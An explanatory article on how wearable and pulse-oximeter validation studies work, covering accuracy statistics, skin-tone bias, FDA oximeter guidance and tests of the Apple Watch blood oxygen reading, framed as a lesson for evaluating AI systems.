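# Apple Watch health metrics and whether wearable validation studies can establish trust in AI systems

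## What a wearable validation study measures

A validation study of a wearable device compares the device's output with a clinical measurement of the same thing in the same people. Makers and doctors test several of the Apple Watch's health functions this way. The watch estimates blood oxygen and notifies wearers of possible irregular heart rhythm, sleep apnea (repeated interruptions of breathing during sleep) and hypertension (high blood pressure). The University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) estimates that about 30 million people in the United States and 200 million worldwide use an Apple Watch. The validation studies are much smaller. Apple's study of the hypertension notification had 2,229 volunteers, of whom 1,863 supplied enough data to analyse, according to a summary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025), which decides whether such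 functions may be sold as medical devices.

Some people would judge AI systems in a similar way. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which models that might create security vulnerabilities would be released only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that followed set up a voluntary evaluation process and no licensing, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) make a more careful version of the proposal in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*. They want AI testing to draw on clinical trials, aviation and car safety, partly because benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) give no assurance about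 how a system performs for different groups of users.

Several of the Apple Watch's features are themselves learned models, meaning software whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules, and this strengthens the comparison with AI systems. If a study of two thousand people can justify using such a feature for tens of millions, it matters which parts of the study justify it.

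### How researchers build a study

The design starts from the intended use, a statement of who should use the device and for what. Apple's hypertension notification is for adults aged 22 or older who are not pregnant and have not been diagnosed with hypertension. The study's sample should resemble this group, and its accuracy figures don't apply to people outside it, such as pregnant wearers.

A validation study then compares the device with a reference test, the clinical measurement that the study takes as the truth. Apple's volunteers wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with an ordinary cuff monitor. An average of at least 130 mmHg systolic or 80 mmHg diastolic counted as hypertension. A weak reference test can make a device look more accurate than it is. Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping Pace with Wearables* that studies of the watch's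 blood oxygen reading mostly compared it with a conventional pulse oximeter, which also estimates oxygen by shining light through the skin. Because both devices use light, they may agree even when they share an error.

Whoever scores the reference test should not know the device's output, and whoever interprets the device's output should not know the reference result, because borderline judgements otherwise drift towards agreement. Researchers should also fix their endpoints and cut-offs before they see the data, because a cut-off fitted to one sample partly reflects chance features of that sample. *A smart watch crosses the threshold into clinical practice* (Khayat and Floyd, 2026) describes a study of a Samsung watch that detects sleep apnea. At its default cut-off, the watch flagged 94.1% of people with the condition and left 66.7% of the others unflagged. A cut-off fitted to those volunteers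 raised the second figure to 94.9% and lowered the first to 82.4%. Researchers would have to test the fitted cut-off on a new sample to learn how much of the improvement is real.

The treatment of missing data usually gets too little attention. In the Samsung study, 57 of 147 participants lacked a valid watch reading on at least one of their two nights in the sleep laboratory, and the researchers filled the gaps with recordings from home. If a study drops such people, its accuracy figure describes only the wearers on whom the sensor worked. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* explains that *STARD 2015*, the thirty-item checklist for reports of test accuracy, includes missing data, cut-offs and blinding.

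A confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the result. Suppose a device flags 80 of 100 people who have a condition. The 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%. If it flags 8 of 10, the estimate is still 80%, but the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. Small samples are a common problem in subgroup analysis, which reports results separately by skin tone, race, sex, age or body size. A study may be large enough overall but include too few people from one group to reveal a serious failure in that group. A finding of "no significant difference" may then mean only that the study could not have detected one. If a group is absent or nearly absent from the sample, the study cannot provide a useful interval for it, however many other people took part.

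### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

When the output is an alert, each participant is a true positive (TP, has the condition and got an alert), a false negative (FN, has the condition but got no alert), a false positive (FP, does not have the condition but got an alert) or a true negative (TN, does not have the condition and got no alert). The accuracy measures are fractions calculated from the number of participants in each category.

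- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of people with the condition whom the device flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the chance that an alert is right.
- Negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN), the chance that the absence of an alert is right.

A wearer who has just received an alert wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the condition is. Suppose 1,000 people use a hypothetical device with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

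| | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| True positives | 80 | 16 |
| False negatives | 20 | 4 |
| False positives | 45 | 49 |
| True negatives | 855 | 931 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80 of 125 (64%) | 16 of 65 (about 25%) |
| Share of non-alerts that are right | 855 of 875 (97.7%) | 931 of 935 (99.6%) |

The device is the same in both columns. In the second there are fewer cases to find and slightly more healthy people to alarm by mistake. With prevalence *p*, the general formula is:

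Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

When a disease is rare, most of a test's alerts can be false even if its specificity is very high. The FDA summary gives figures for Viz HCM, hospital software that checks electrocardiograms for signs of thickened heart muscle. Its specificity is 99.1%, but at a prevalence of 0.2%, only 13.7% of its alerts are correct.

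### The spectrum effect

In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between populations, though the example so far has held them constant while prevalence changed. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) call this variation the spectrum effect in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. It usually occurs because populations differ in their mix of mild, severe and healthy people. For example, a device that catches 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones would find 82 of 100 cases if 80 were severe and 20 mild, but 58 if 20 were severe and 80 mild. A study could therefore honestly report a sensitivity of either 82% or 58% for the same device.

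Specificity shifts for a related reason. People without the condition may have other illnesses that resemble it, as *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* points out in a study of stomach infection. Recruiting only the very sick and the very healthy can bring accuracy close to 100%, according to *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods*. Smartwatch studies of heart rhythm may have this problem. One meta-analysis that Doherty and colleagues cover put the sensitivity of smartwatches for rhythm disorders at 100% and the specificity at 95%, but most participants in studies of this kind already had a diagnosis.

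As a rule of thumb, Usher-Smith and colleagues suggest that a test developed where a disease is common will typically show lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. The Samsung watch's specificity fits this pattern. Researchers testing the watch recruited people with diagnosed apnea or a high risk of it, and measured a specificity of 66.7% at the default cut-off, compared with 87.7% in the FDA's summary for the device. Participants without apnea in such a sample are likely to be near-cases, who are harder for any test to distinguish from people with the condition. The home recordings may also explain part of the gap.

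Khayat and Floyd also attribute the study's positive predictive values, which were above 95%, to "spectrum bias". The values were high mainly because apnea was common in the study, where 97 of the 147 participants had moderate to severe apnea on both nights. In a population where one person in ten has it, the default cut-off would be right in only about 24% of alerts, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

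### Errors in a number

Blood oxygen calls for a different measure, because the output is a number. Doctors write SaO2 for the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, measured in a drawn sample, and SpO2 for the estimate that an instrument makes with light through the skin. The usual accuracy figure is the root mean square error, which the standards write as Arms. For *n* paired readings:

Arms = √[ Σ(SpO2 − SaO2)² / *n* ]

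The squared figure splits exactly into two parts:

Arms² = bias² + scatter²

Bias is the average signed error, and scatter is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. An oximeter with no bias and a scatter of 3 percentage points has an Arms of 3, and so does one with a bias of 2.4 points and a scatter of 1.8. The second is less safe because averaging repeated readings shrinks scatter but not bias. It will keep reading 2.4 points too high on average, which may hide a dangerous fall in oxygen.

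Pooling can also hide a bias that affects one group. Suppose a device has no bias in the group that supplies 85% of the readings but reads 3 points too high in the group that supplies the other 15%, with a scatter of 2 points in both. The pooled Arms is about 2.3, compared with 3.6 in the smaller group.

Skin tone is the obvious grouping for any optical sensor, because melanin absorbs light, and researchers record it in three ways. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types. Dermatologists devised it to describe how skin burns and tans in the sun, so it serves only roughly as a measure of colour. The Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades that an observer matches by eye, with more room at the dark end. The individual typology angle comes from an instrument that measures the skin's lightness (L*) and its position between blue and yellow (b*):

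Angle = arctan[(L* − 50) / b*] × 180/π

A larger angle means lighter skin. Very light skin has an angle above 55 degrees, and the darkest category is below −30 degrees. The FDA's proposed rules for oximeters use both the Monk scale and the angle. Apple's hypertension study used Fitzpatrick types and compared a combined group of types I to IV with types V and VI. Such broad groups can hide a problem that affects only the darkest skin.

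### Accuracy and benefit

Calling a watch "validated" can mean at least three things: that its sensor measures a quantity accurately, that its alerts find people who have the condition, or that its wearers end up in better health. Each claim needs its own evidence. The hypertension notification shows no blood pressure value, so a study can check only whether its alerts pick out the right people. An accurate alert improves health only if it leads to useful treatment. Khayat and Floyd note that the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, does not support testing people without symptoms for sleep apnea, because the evidence on accuracy is insufficient and the evidence on health outcomes is inconsistent.

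A feature can even harm people it doesn't alert. Researchers at the University of Utah warn that some wearers who get no hypertension alert may skip a proper cuff measurement. A validation study in which everyone wears the watch and takes the reference test cannot show whether the feature improves health. That would require a trial that randomly turns the feature on for some people and off for others, then follows both groups.

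### Clearance, wellness products and locked algorithms

FDA clearance is permission to market a medical device for a stated use. Most AI-enabled devices, about 1,450 so far, obtained it by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The two devices can be quite different. Apple's hypertension notification, which laypeople use at home, was cleared by comparison with Viz HCM, hospital software for a different heart condition. Apple still had to supply a clinical study, but this process is less demanding than the drug approval that Hassett had in mind.

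Under the FDA's current policy, described by Roberts and Deoras in *Refresh on General Wellness* (2026), low-risk general wellness products need no review before sale. A wearable may estimate blood pressure or blood oxygen if its maker offers the numbers solely for wellness. Any values that mimic clinical ones must be validated, though the manufacturer's own testing can suffice. The product may suggest that its user see a professional, but it may not name a disease. It is a little odd that a watch displaying a blood pressure figure for "recovery" can go on sale without review, while one that mentions hypertension needs clearance even if it displays no figure. The Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) that the policy does not specifically address AI-enabled products.

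For learned models, it also matters that people use the same software researchers tested. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after release.

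Apple's hypertension notification is a locked learned model. Engineers trained a neural network on unlabelled sensor data from over 86,000 people, added a simpler model trained on over 9,800 people with home blood pressure readings, and froze the result before a final test on held-back data. Apple also used machine learning to build its sleep apnea notification, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, which cites the company's announcement. Both features have a change control plan, a list of future modifications that the FDA accepted in advance. Under the hypertension plan, Apple may retrain the model if it locks each new version before release and shows in a new test that it performs no worse than the original, within a set margin. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random is not locked, even if nobody changes its model, because the same input can produce different outputs.

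### How much of the market anyone has tested

Cleared features are better studied than the rest of the field. Doherty and colleagues maintain a living umbrella review, a review of systematic reviews that they update as new ones appear. They listed 310 consumer wearables released since 2003 and found published tests of 34 of them, or 11%, for at least one measurement. Assuming that each device reports five common quantities (steps, heart rate, sleep, physical activity and energy use), covering every quantity on every device would take 1,550 tests. They found 54, or 3.5%.

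These percentages count devices that researchers tested, whether or not they did well. They leave out studies that no systematic review had picked up, so the true coverage is probably higher. Counting only high-quality studies would lower the percentages. Of 249 validation studies in the review, 166 used an accepted reference test, and only 75 of those analysed the results appropriately.

The evidence also lags behind the products. The review's search dates from June 2024, but its newest study appeared in August 2022, and by then every device it covered had left the market or had a successor. Wearable research also tends to use healthy participants, as *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* found in 2026 when it looked for evidence on patients with lasting illness after an infection.

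## The fingertip pulse oximeter and skin tone

A fingertip pulse oximeter is a small clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers compare its readings with arterial blood samples, and the FDA reviews the results before clearing it for medical use. Some models still read too high in people with dark skin, so a patient who is short of oxygen can look safe. The anaesthetist Michael Lipnick and colleagues note that the first reports of this problem appeared nearly 40 years ago, in an article Medical Brief reprinted as *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Oximeters with this flaw could still pass the official test, which pooled everyone's readings into a single error figure.

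### From two colours of light to a percentage

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, changes colour when it binds oxygen. It then absorbs more infrared light and less red light. An oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger, typically at 660 and 940 nanometres, and measures how much of each comes out.

Skin, bone and veins also absorb light, so the device uses the pulse to pick out the arteries. Each heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger, and the light reaching the detector dips slightly. For each colour the oximeter divides the size of the dip by the steady level of light. It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

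R = (red dip / red steady level) / (infrared dip / infrared steady level)

The oximeter converts R to SpO2 using a calibration curve, which manufacturers draw by lowering volunteers' blood oxygen and comparing R with arterial blood samples. A common textbook approximation is SpO2 = 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.4 gives 100% and an R of 1 gives 85%. R rises as oxygen falls for physical reasons, but the percentage assigned to each value of R comes from the volunteers' measurements.

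Melanin does not appear to cancel out of this calculation completely, according to the FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024). In principle it should, because it doesn't pulse and so dims the dip and the steady level by the same fraction. If it blocks half the red light, both halve and their ratio stays the same.

One likely reason is that an oximeter's light-emitting diodes produce a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The red light that gets through dark skin therefore has a slightly longer average wavelength, at which haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. The red dip shrinks, so R falls and the reading rises. With the approximation above, a fall of 0.08 in R adds 2 percentage points. The error should grow as oxygen drops, because the shift affects haemoglobin without oxygen, which then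 makes up more of the total.

Lasers emit a much narrower band of wavelengths and should largely avoid the problem. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports a pilot test of this idea, but the test had only nine darkly and nine lightly pigmented volunteers and could easily have missed a modest difference.

A weak pulse may matter too. The FDA cites a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) study that found racial differences in accuracy when little blood was pulsing through the finger. An oximeter that withheld its reading until the signal was strong enough might do better. Lipnick and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how skin interacts with oximeters, or why only some models seem to be affected.

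### How a biased oximeter could pass

Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, a manufacturer tested an oximeter on at least ten healthy adults in a laboratory. Staff lowered each volunteer's arterial oxygen saturation in steps from 100% to 70% and compared the oximeter's readings with blood samples. At least two volunteers, or 15% of the group if that was more, were to be "darkly pigmented", a term that Medical Brief criticises as subjective. The root mean square error (Arms) over all readings could be at most 3 percentage points for most sensors, or 3.5 for ear clips and sensors that use reflected light.

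Suppose that two of ten volunteers have dark skin and everyone supplies the same number of readings. The oximeter has no bias in the other eight, and its scatter is 2 points in everybody. If it reads *b* points too high in the two darker-skinned volunteers, then:

Arms² = 2² + 0.2 × *b*²

Setting Arms to the limit of 3 gives *b* = 5. The oximeter could read 5 points too high in both darker-skinned volunteers and still pass. A similar patient with a true saturation of 87% would see 92% on average. For any limit *L*, scatter *s* and share *w* of readings from the affected group, the largest bias that can pass is:

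*b* = √[(*L*² − *s*²) / *w*]

Raising the share of dark-skinned volunteers from 20% to 25% lowers the hidden bias only from 5 points to about 4.5, so recruiting more of them doesn't solve the problem if the analysis still pools their readings with everyone else's. Reducing the scatter allows a larger hidden bias, because it leaves more of the permitted error for bias. An oximeter with a scatter of 1 point can have a hidden bias of 6.3 points.

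Laboratory evidence of bias existed well before 2013. Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005) tested three oximeters in *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*. When true saturation was between 60% and 70%, the devices read an average of 3.56 points too high in dark skin and 0.37 points too high in light skin. Readings were no more scattered in dark skin, so the extra error was systematic. The gap between skin tones ranged from 2.35 points for a Nonin device to 4.30 for a Nellcor. The Nellcor's readings differed by skin tone at every level of oxygen, while the Nonin's differed only below 70%, outside the range of the official test.

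Manufacturers were slow to mention race or skin colour in public documents. Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues searched 767 FDA clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, according to the trade magazine Sleep Review. The terms appeared in 17 of 412 summaries from before the guidance (4.1%), 12 of 87 from 2013 to 2015 (13.8%) and 67 of 268 from 2016 to 2024 (25%). The FDA receives more data than the summaries contain, so a company whose summary omits skin tone may still have tested people with darker skin, but a hospital choosing an oximeter usually could not find out whether it had.

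### Hidden low oxygen in patients

The issue drew wide attention in December 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Sjoding and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that used hospital records to compare oximeter readings with arterial blood samples in Black and white patients. They defined hidden low oxygen as an oximeter reading of 92% to 96% when arterial saturation was below 88%. This happened roughly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, according to ICCN's *We have been auditing the wrong layer* (2026), an article for intensive-care staff. The FDA responded with a safety warning in February 2021.

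The study was limited because it was retrospective and nobody had measured the patients' skin tone, as the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation noted in its statement on the subject. Its measure was the share of reassuring readings that were wrong, which, like a predictive value, depends on how common low oxygen is. If the Black patients in the records were short of oxygen more often, more of their reassuring readings would be wrong even if the oximeters made the same errors in everyone. ICCN mentions a published critique that attributes part of the reported bias in such studies to their design.

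*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, January 2026) is a better-designed study. It tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home. The researchers took 11,018 pairs of readings from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units and measured skin colour with an instrument. When the arterial result showed low oxygen, they checked how often the oximeter missed it, and they adjusted for how low the oxygen was. This makes it much less likely that a difference in how sick the groups were explains the findings.

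On average, the five models read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin, but the effect on missed cases was much larger. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When arterial saturation was 92% or less, the models still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements in lighter skin, depending on the model, and in 7.6% to 62.2% of those in darker skin. Each model's rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high in darker skin as in lighter skin.

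A small average shift can do this because many readings lie close to the cut-off, and an extra point carries them over it. For the same reason, false alarms became less common in darker skin. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, as they would if a lower cut-off had been used for these patients. This bias has little effect on a pooled Arms. In the ten-volunteer example, a bias of 1.5 points in the two darker-skinned people would raise it only from 2.0 to 2.1.

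The error also affects whatever uses the reading. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that oxygen-based scoring detected about 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones. Models trained on the readings can be affected too. ICCN describes an experiment by Martins, Matos and colleagues, who trained two otherwise identical models to predict which patients would die, one using oximeter readings and the other arterial values. In patients whose oximeter read at least 3% too high, sensitivity was 0.59 for the oximeter model and 0.63 for the arterial model. An audit of only the model's code and training procedure would not find the cause.

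### The FDA's 2025 draft

The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) proposed a much more demanding test. It recommends at least 150 healthy participants and 3,000 pairs of readings. Staff would compare each person's forehead with the Monk scale and measure the individual typology angle on the forehead and where the sensor's light enters the skin. At least a quarter of participants would come from each of three groups of Monk shades (1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10). At least half of the darkest group would need a forehead angle of −50 degrees or below.

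An oximeter would have to meet three criteria:

1. Arms is below 3 points across all participants.
2. The largest difference in bias between any two Monk groups is below 3.5 points when arterial saturation is 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is higher.
3. The difference in bias across a 100-degree change in skin angle stays within the same two limits.

The manufacturer would have to show each result with statistical confidence. For Arms, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, not just the estimate, would have to be below 3. An oximeter with an estimate of 2.8 and an interval from 2.5 to 3.1 would meet the 2013 limit but fail the new requirement. In 2022, an expert panel had proposed lowering the limit, but the FDA kept it at 3 and asked for stronger evidence that a device meets it.

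Other parts of the draft make it harder to overstate a device's accuracy. Participants in the calibration study could not also take part in the accuracy study. Everyone who enrolled would stay in the analysis, and the manufacturer would report how many readings were missing or invalid.

At the end of 2026 this was still a proposal. In the spring, the FDA's web page for the document was labeled "Not for implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October the agency placed the final version among its second-tier priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The FDA publishes documents in that tier if it has the resources. Even a final version would be a recommendation, not a legal requirement. According to the FDA's announcement, it would not cover oximeters sold for wellness or sport, so it would not apply to a watch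 that offers blood oxygen only as a wellness feature.

Manufacturers still advertise the pooled figure. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports the company's claim of an Arms of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. A figure that low allows less hidden bias. If a quarter of the readings came from people with dark skin and the scatter was 1 point, the formula above allows a bias of up to 2.5 points in that group, which would still exceed the draft's limit of 1.5 points for saturations above 85%.

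### Thirty-four oximeters under old and new criteria

In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025), Hughes, Chen and colleagues at UCSF tested 34 common oximeters on healthy adults whose arterial saturation they lowered to as little as 70%. They planned to test each device on at least 24 people, with at least a quarter of each group darkly pigmented, and recorded each person's Monk shade and skin angle. They then judged the same devices by the existing criteria and by the ones they expected from the FDA and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the global standard for oximeters.

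| Criteria | Main requirement | Oximeters that passed |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 | Arms of 4 points or less | 28 of 34 |
| FDA, 2013 | Arms of 3 points or less | 22 of 34 |
| ISO, anticipated | Limits on Arms and on the difference between skin tones | 21 of 34 |
| FDA, anticipated | Stricter limits on both, shown with statistical confidence | 1 of 34 |

Much of the drop in the last row may come from the small number of volunteers, so the row doesn't prove that 33 oximeters are unsafe for dark-skinned patients. The FDA designed its criteria for 150 people, and a confidence interval from 24 people is about two and a half times as wide.

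An oximeter with no skin-tone bias can still fail a test for bias if too few people are tested. Suppose its average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With six people in the lightest group and six in the darkest, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend at least 1.7 points either side of the estimate. The limit above 85% saturation is 1.5 points, so the device would fail. With 38 people in each group, as in a study of 150, the margin would shrink to about 0.7 points and the device would usually pass. Hughes and colleagues did find that more oximeters passed when they tested more than 24 people.

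Eleven of the 34 oximeters had a more positive bias in people with dark finger skin than in people with light finger skin. Their median difference was 1.42 points, according to ICCN, which cites the version that *Anesthesia & Analgesia* published in April 2026. The other 23 suggest that a manufacturer can build an oximeter without this problem, but groups this small can miss a real difference. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, an earlier test of cheaper devices, nine of the eleven performed worse in the darkest skin than in the lightest. Many people whose skin was judged dark by eye were not in the dark category when the instrument measured them, so a company could have met the old quota with volunteers who were not very dark.

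Whether an oximeter passes can depend on which volunteers are tested. Hughes and colleagues simulated the selection of different participants and found that 18 of the 34 oximeters could either pass or fail. A pass or fail result also discards information. Two oximeters with an Arms of 2.9 and 3.1 are practically the same, but only the first can be sold with a claim to meet the standard.

Whoever controls the study benefits from this kind of chance. A borderline device with a 50% chance of passing with each new group will pass at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. Lipnick and colleagues note that manufacturers can oversee their own tests and don't have to provide independent data. Some manufacturers also warm the volunteers' hands, which strengthens the pulse signal and may mask differences between skin tones. The draft calls for companies to report the signal's strength but does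 not forbid warming the hands.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the ISO and FDA proposals give "strikingly different assessments", but they do not treat the FDA's new criteria as the correct ones. They say that both the group sizes and the limits on skin-tone differences need more work. In the Medical Brief article, study co-author Lipnick and his colleagues say that the FDA based its limits on preliminary data from only one or two oximeters. They also calculate that a study could satisfy the draft even if only 12.5% of its participants were objectively dark-skinned, because the measured angle applies to only half of the darkest quarter.

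They also object to a fixed minimum of 150 people, because testing an accurate, consistent oximeter takes fewer volunteers than testing an erratic one. Perhaps only one or two manufacturers could run such large studies soon, which might raise prices and reduce access to oximeters. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association went further and asked the FDA to withdraw the draft and adopt the future ISO standard. A draft of that standard requires only 24 participants, six of them from the three darkest Monk shades, and judging by the UCSF results, it would be far easier to pass than the FDA's test.

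None of these proposals requires a test on sick people, although hospitals use oximeters mainly on them. Patients in intensive care often have poor circulation, and oximeters can be less accurate on them than on volunteers. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* tested three oximeters on 100 patients in 2026, and two exceeded the FDA's 3-point limit, with Arms values of 3.36 and 3.61. It did not show a bias by skin tone. The American College of Cardiology (2025) reported that oximeters also performed worse than the regulatory standard in EquiOx, another intensive-care study. They read too low on average but too high in 20% of observations, and that share differed between skin-tone groups. Trials in patients are hard to run because people with low but stable oxygen are rare in well-equipped hospitals. Lipnick and colleagues therefore suggest making the laboratory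 test resemble hospital conditions more closely.

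## The blood oxygen reading on the Apple Watch

The Apple Watch estimates blood oxygen much as a fingertip oximeter does, but at the wrist. Apple sells the feature for fitness and wellness. Evidence on its accuracy comes from Apple's own study and several small university studies, which disagree about how well the watch measures low oxygen.

### Measuring oxygen at the wrist

A fingertip clip sends light through the finger to a detector on the other side. A wrist is too thick for that, so the watch has its lights and detectors side by side on its back and measures the light that scatters back out of the skin. It then calculates blood oxygen in the conventional way, according to a white paper by Apple (2022).

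The pulse is weaker at the wrist than at the finger, so small disturbances affect the reading more. Movement can mask the pulse, so the wearer has to keep still for 15 seconds. In some arm positions the veins pulse along with the arteries, and because venous blood carries less oxygen, the reading may be too low. A loose band can make it too high or too low. The app gives no number if the signal is poor.

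Dark skin reflects less light, so the watch compensates by brightening its lights and making its detectors more sensitive. This strengthens the signal but would not correct the shift in red wavelength that probably makes some fingertip oximeters read too high in dark skin.

On its support page, Apple describes the readings as "not intended for medical use", which rules out even consulting a doctor about them. This wording helps keep the feature among the wellness products that are not subject to FDA review or the accuracy limits for medical oximeters. *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), a summary of the current policy by the law firm Cooley, states that such a product must also not replace an authorised device. Apple's white paper nevertheless compares the watch's accuracy to that of hospital devices.

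### Apple's own test

Apple hired a laboratory to lower the blood oxygen of 50 healthy adults from about 100% to 70% while drawing arterial blood. Data from the first 26 people set the watch's calibration curve, and the other 24 tested it. The root mean square error (Arms) was 1.77 percentage points in the calibration group and 2.18 in the test group.

Apple's headline figure of 1.97 pools the two groups, which makes the watch look more accurate because a curve naturally fits the people whose data were used to create it. The fairer figure is 2.18 (95% interval 1.55 to 2.84), which would still meet the FDA's 2013 limit of 3.5 for sensors that use reflected light.

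Apple analyzed the data itself and left out periods when the wrist moved or was in a bad position. Three of the 50 volunteers wore the watch too loosely, and without those three the pooled error would have been 1.67. Loose bands are probably more common among people who put the watch on without supervision.

### Nine volunteers at low oxygen

An independent test gave a much worse result. Jiang, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Wearable Pulse Oximetry During Controlled Hypoxia Induction*, tested an Apple Watch Series 7 and a Masimo MightySat Rx, an FDA-cleared fingertip oximeter, at Duke University. Nine healthy volunteers aged 19 to 28 lay down and breathed through a mask that controlled their oxygen. The researchers lowered their blood oxygen saturation in steps from about 100% to 60%, let them recover for half an hour, and lowered it again with a brief rise partway. At each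 step they drew two arterial blood samples and took a reading from each device alongside, which gave 308 comparisons.

| | Apple Watch Series 7 | Masimo MightySat Rx |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 points of the blood value | 99 (32%) | 151 (49%) |
| More than 2 points too high | 174 (56%) | 137 (44%) |
| More than 2 points too low | 11 (4%) | 17 (6%) |
| No reading | 24 (8%) | 3 (1%) |
| Arms, all readings | 4.63 | 2.98 |
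| Arms, true saturation below 88% | 5.82 | 3.52 |
| Average error, true saturation below 88% | 4.99 too high | 1.96 too high |

The last two rows let us separate bias from scatter. Below 88%, the watch's scatter was √(5.82² − 4.99²), or about 3.0 points, and the clip's was 2.9. Nearly all of the watch's extra error compared with the clip was therefore a consistent bias toward high readings, so averaging several readings would not help. A new calibration curve might help if the bias is similar in most people.

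Hidden low oxygen, defined here as a reading above 92% when arterial saturation was below 88%, occurred in 6 of 150 watch readings and 3 of 164 clip readings. These counts are low partly because many samples were far below 88%, where even a reading 7 points too high stays under 92%. Jiang and colleagues expect more cases among people just below 88%, since the watch's average error exceeds the 4-point gap between the two thresholds. This expectation may be too pessimistic. The watch's Arms fell from 7.26 at the lowest saturations to 2.27 at the highest, so its bias near 88% is probably less than 5 points.

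The study had nine participants, one fewer than even the minimum in the FDA's 2013 guidance. The 308 samples are repeated measurements of those nine people, so the 95% interval for the watch's Arms below 88% saturation, from 5.32 to 6.31, is probably too narrow. No participant had skin in the darkest category (an angle below −30 degrees), and the darkest measured −27, so the study cannot show how the watch performs on very dark skin.

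The Duke volunteers' oxygen also went below 70%, where the official test stops and errors are largest. This probably explains only part of the gap between the Duke results and Apple's. The watch model, software, fit and method of analysis differed too, and with nine people, chance could have played a large part.

### Why earlier studies looked better

Most earlier studies were more favourable. *Accuracy of the Apple Watch Oxygen Saturation Measurement in Adults* (Windisch, Schröder and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of the Series 6 with 973 participants. Four reached positive conclusions, and the correlations between the watch and an ordinary oximeter ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. One of these studies, *Comparison of SpO2 and heart rate values on Apple Watch* (Pipek, Nascimento and colleagues, 2021), found a correlation of 0.81 in 100 people, most of whom had lung disease, and called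 the watch reliable under controlled conditions.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of readings follow a straight line when plotted against each other, even if the readings aren't equal. Suppose a watch is right at 97% but its reading drops only half a point for each point of real decline. It would show 91% when the true value is 85%, yet its correlation with the true values would be 1. In a clinic where nearly everyone is close to 97%, its average error would also be close to zero.

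Correlation depends on the sample as well. For a device with no bias and purely random error:

*r* = spread of true values / √(spread² + error²)

A device with a random error of 2 points is equally accurate whether the true values have a standard deviation of 3 points or 10, but the correlation between its readings and the true values is 0.83 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

The limits of agreement are a more useful measure. They give the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between two devices. For Pipek and colleagues' patients, whose oxygen averaged about 94%, the limits ran from 2.7 percentage points below the oximeter's reading to 4.1 above it. In the one reviewed study that gave healthy volunteers low-oxygen air, the limits were wider, at almost 6 points either way.

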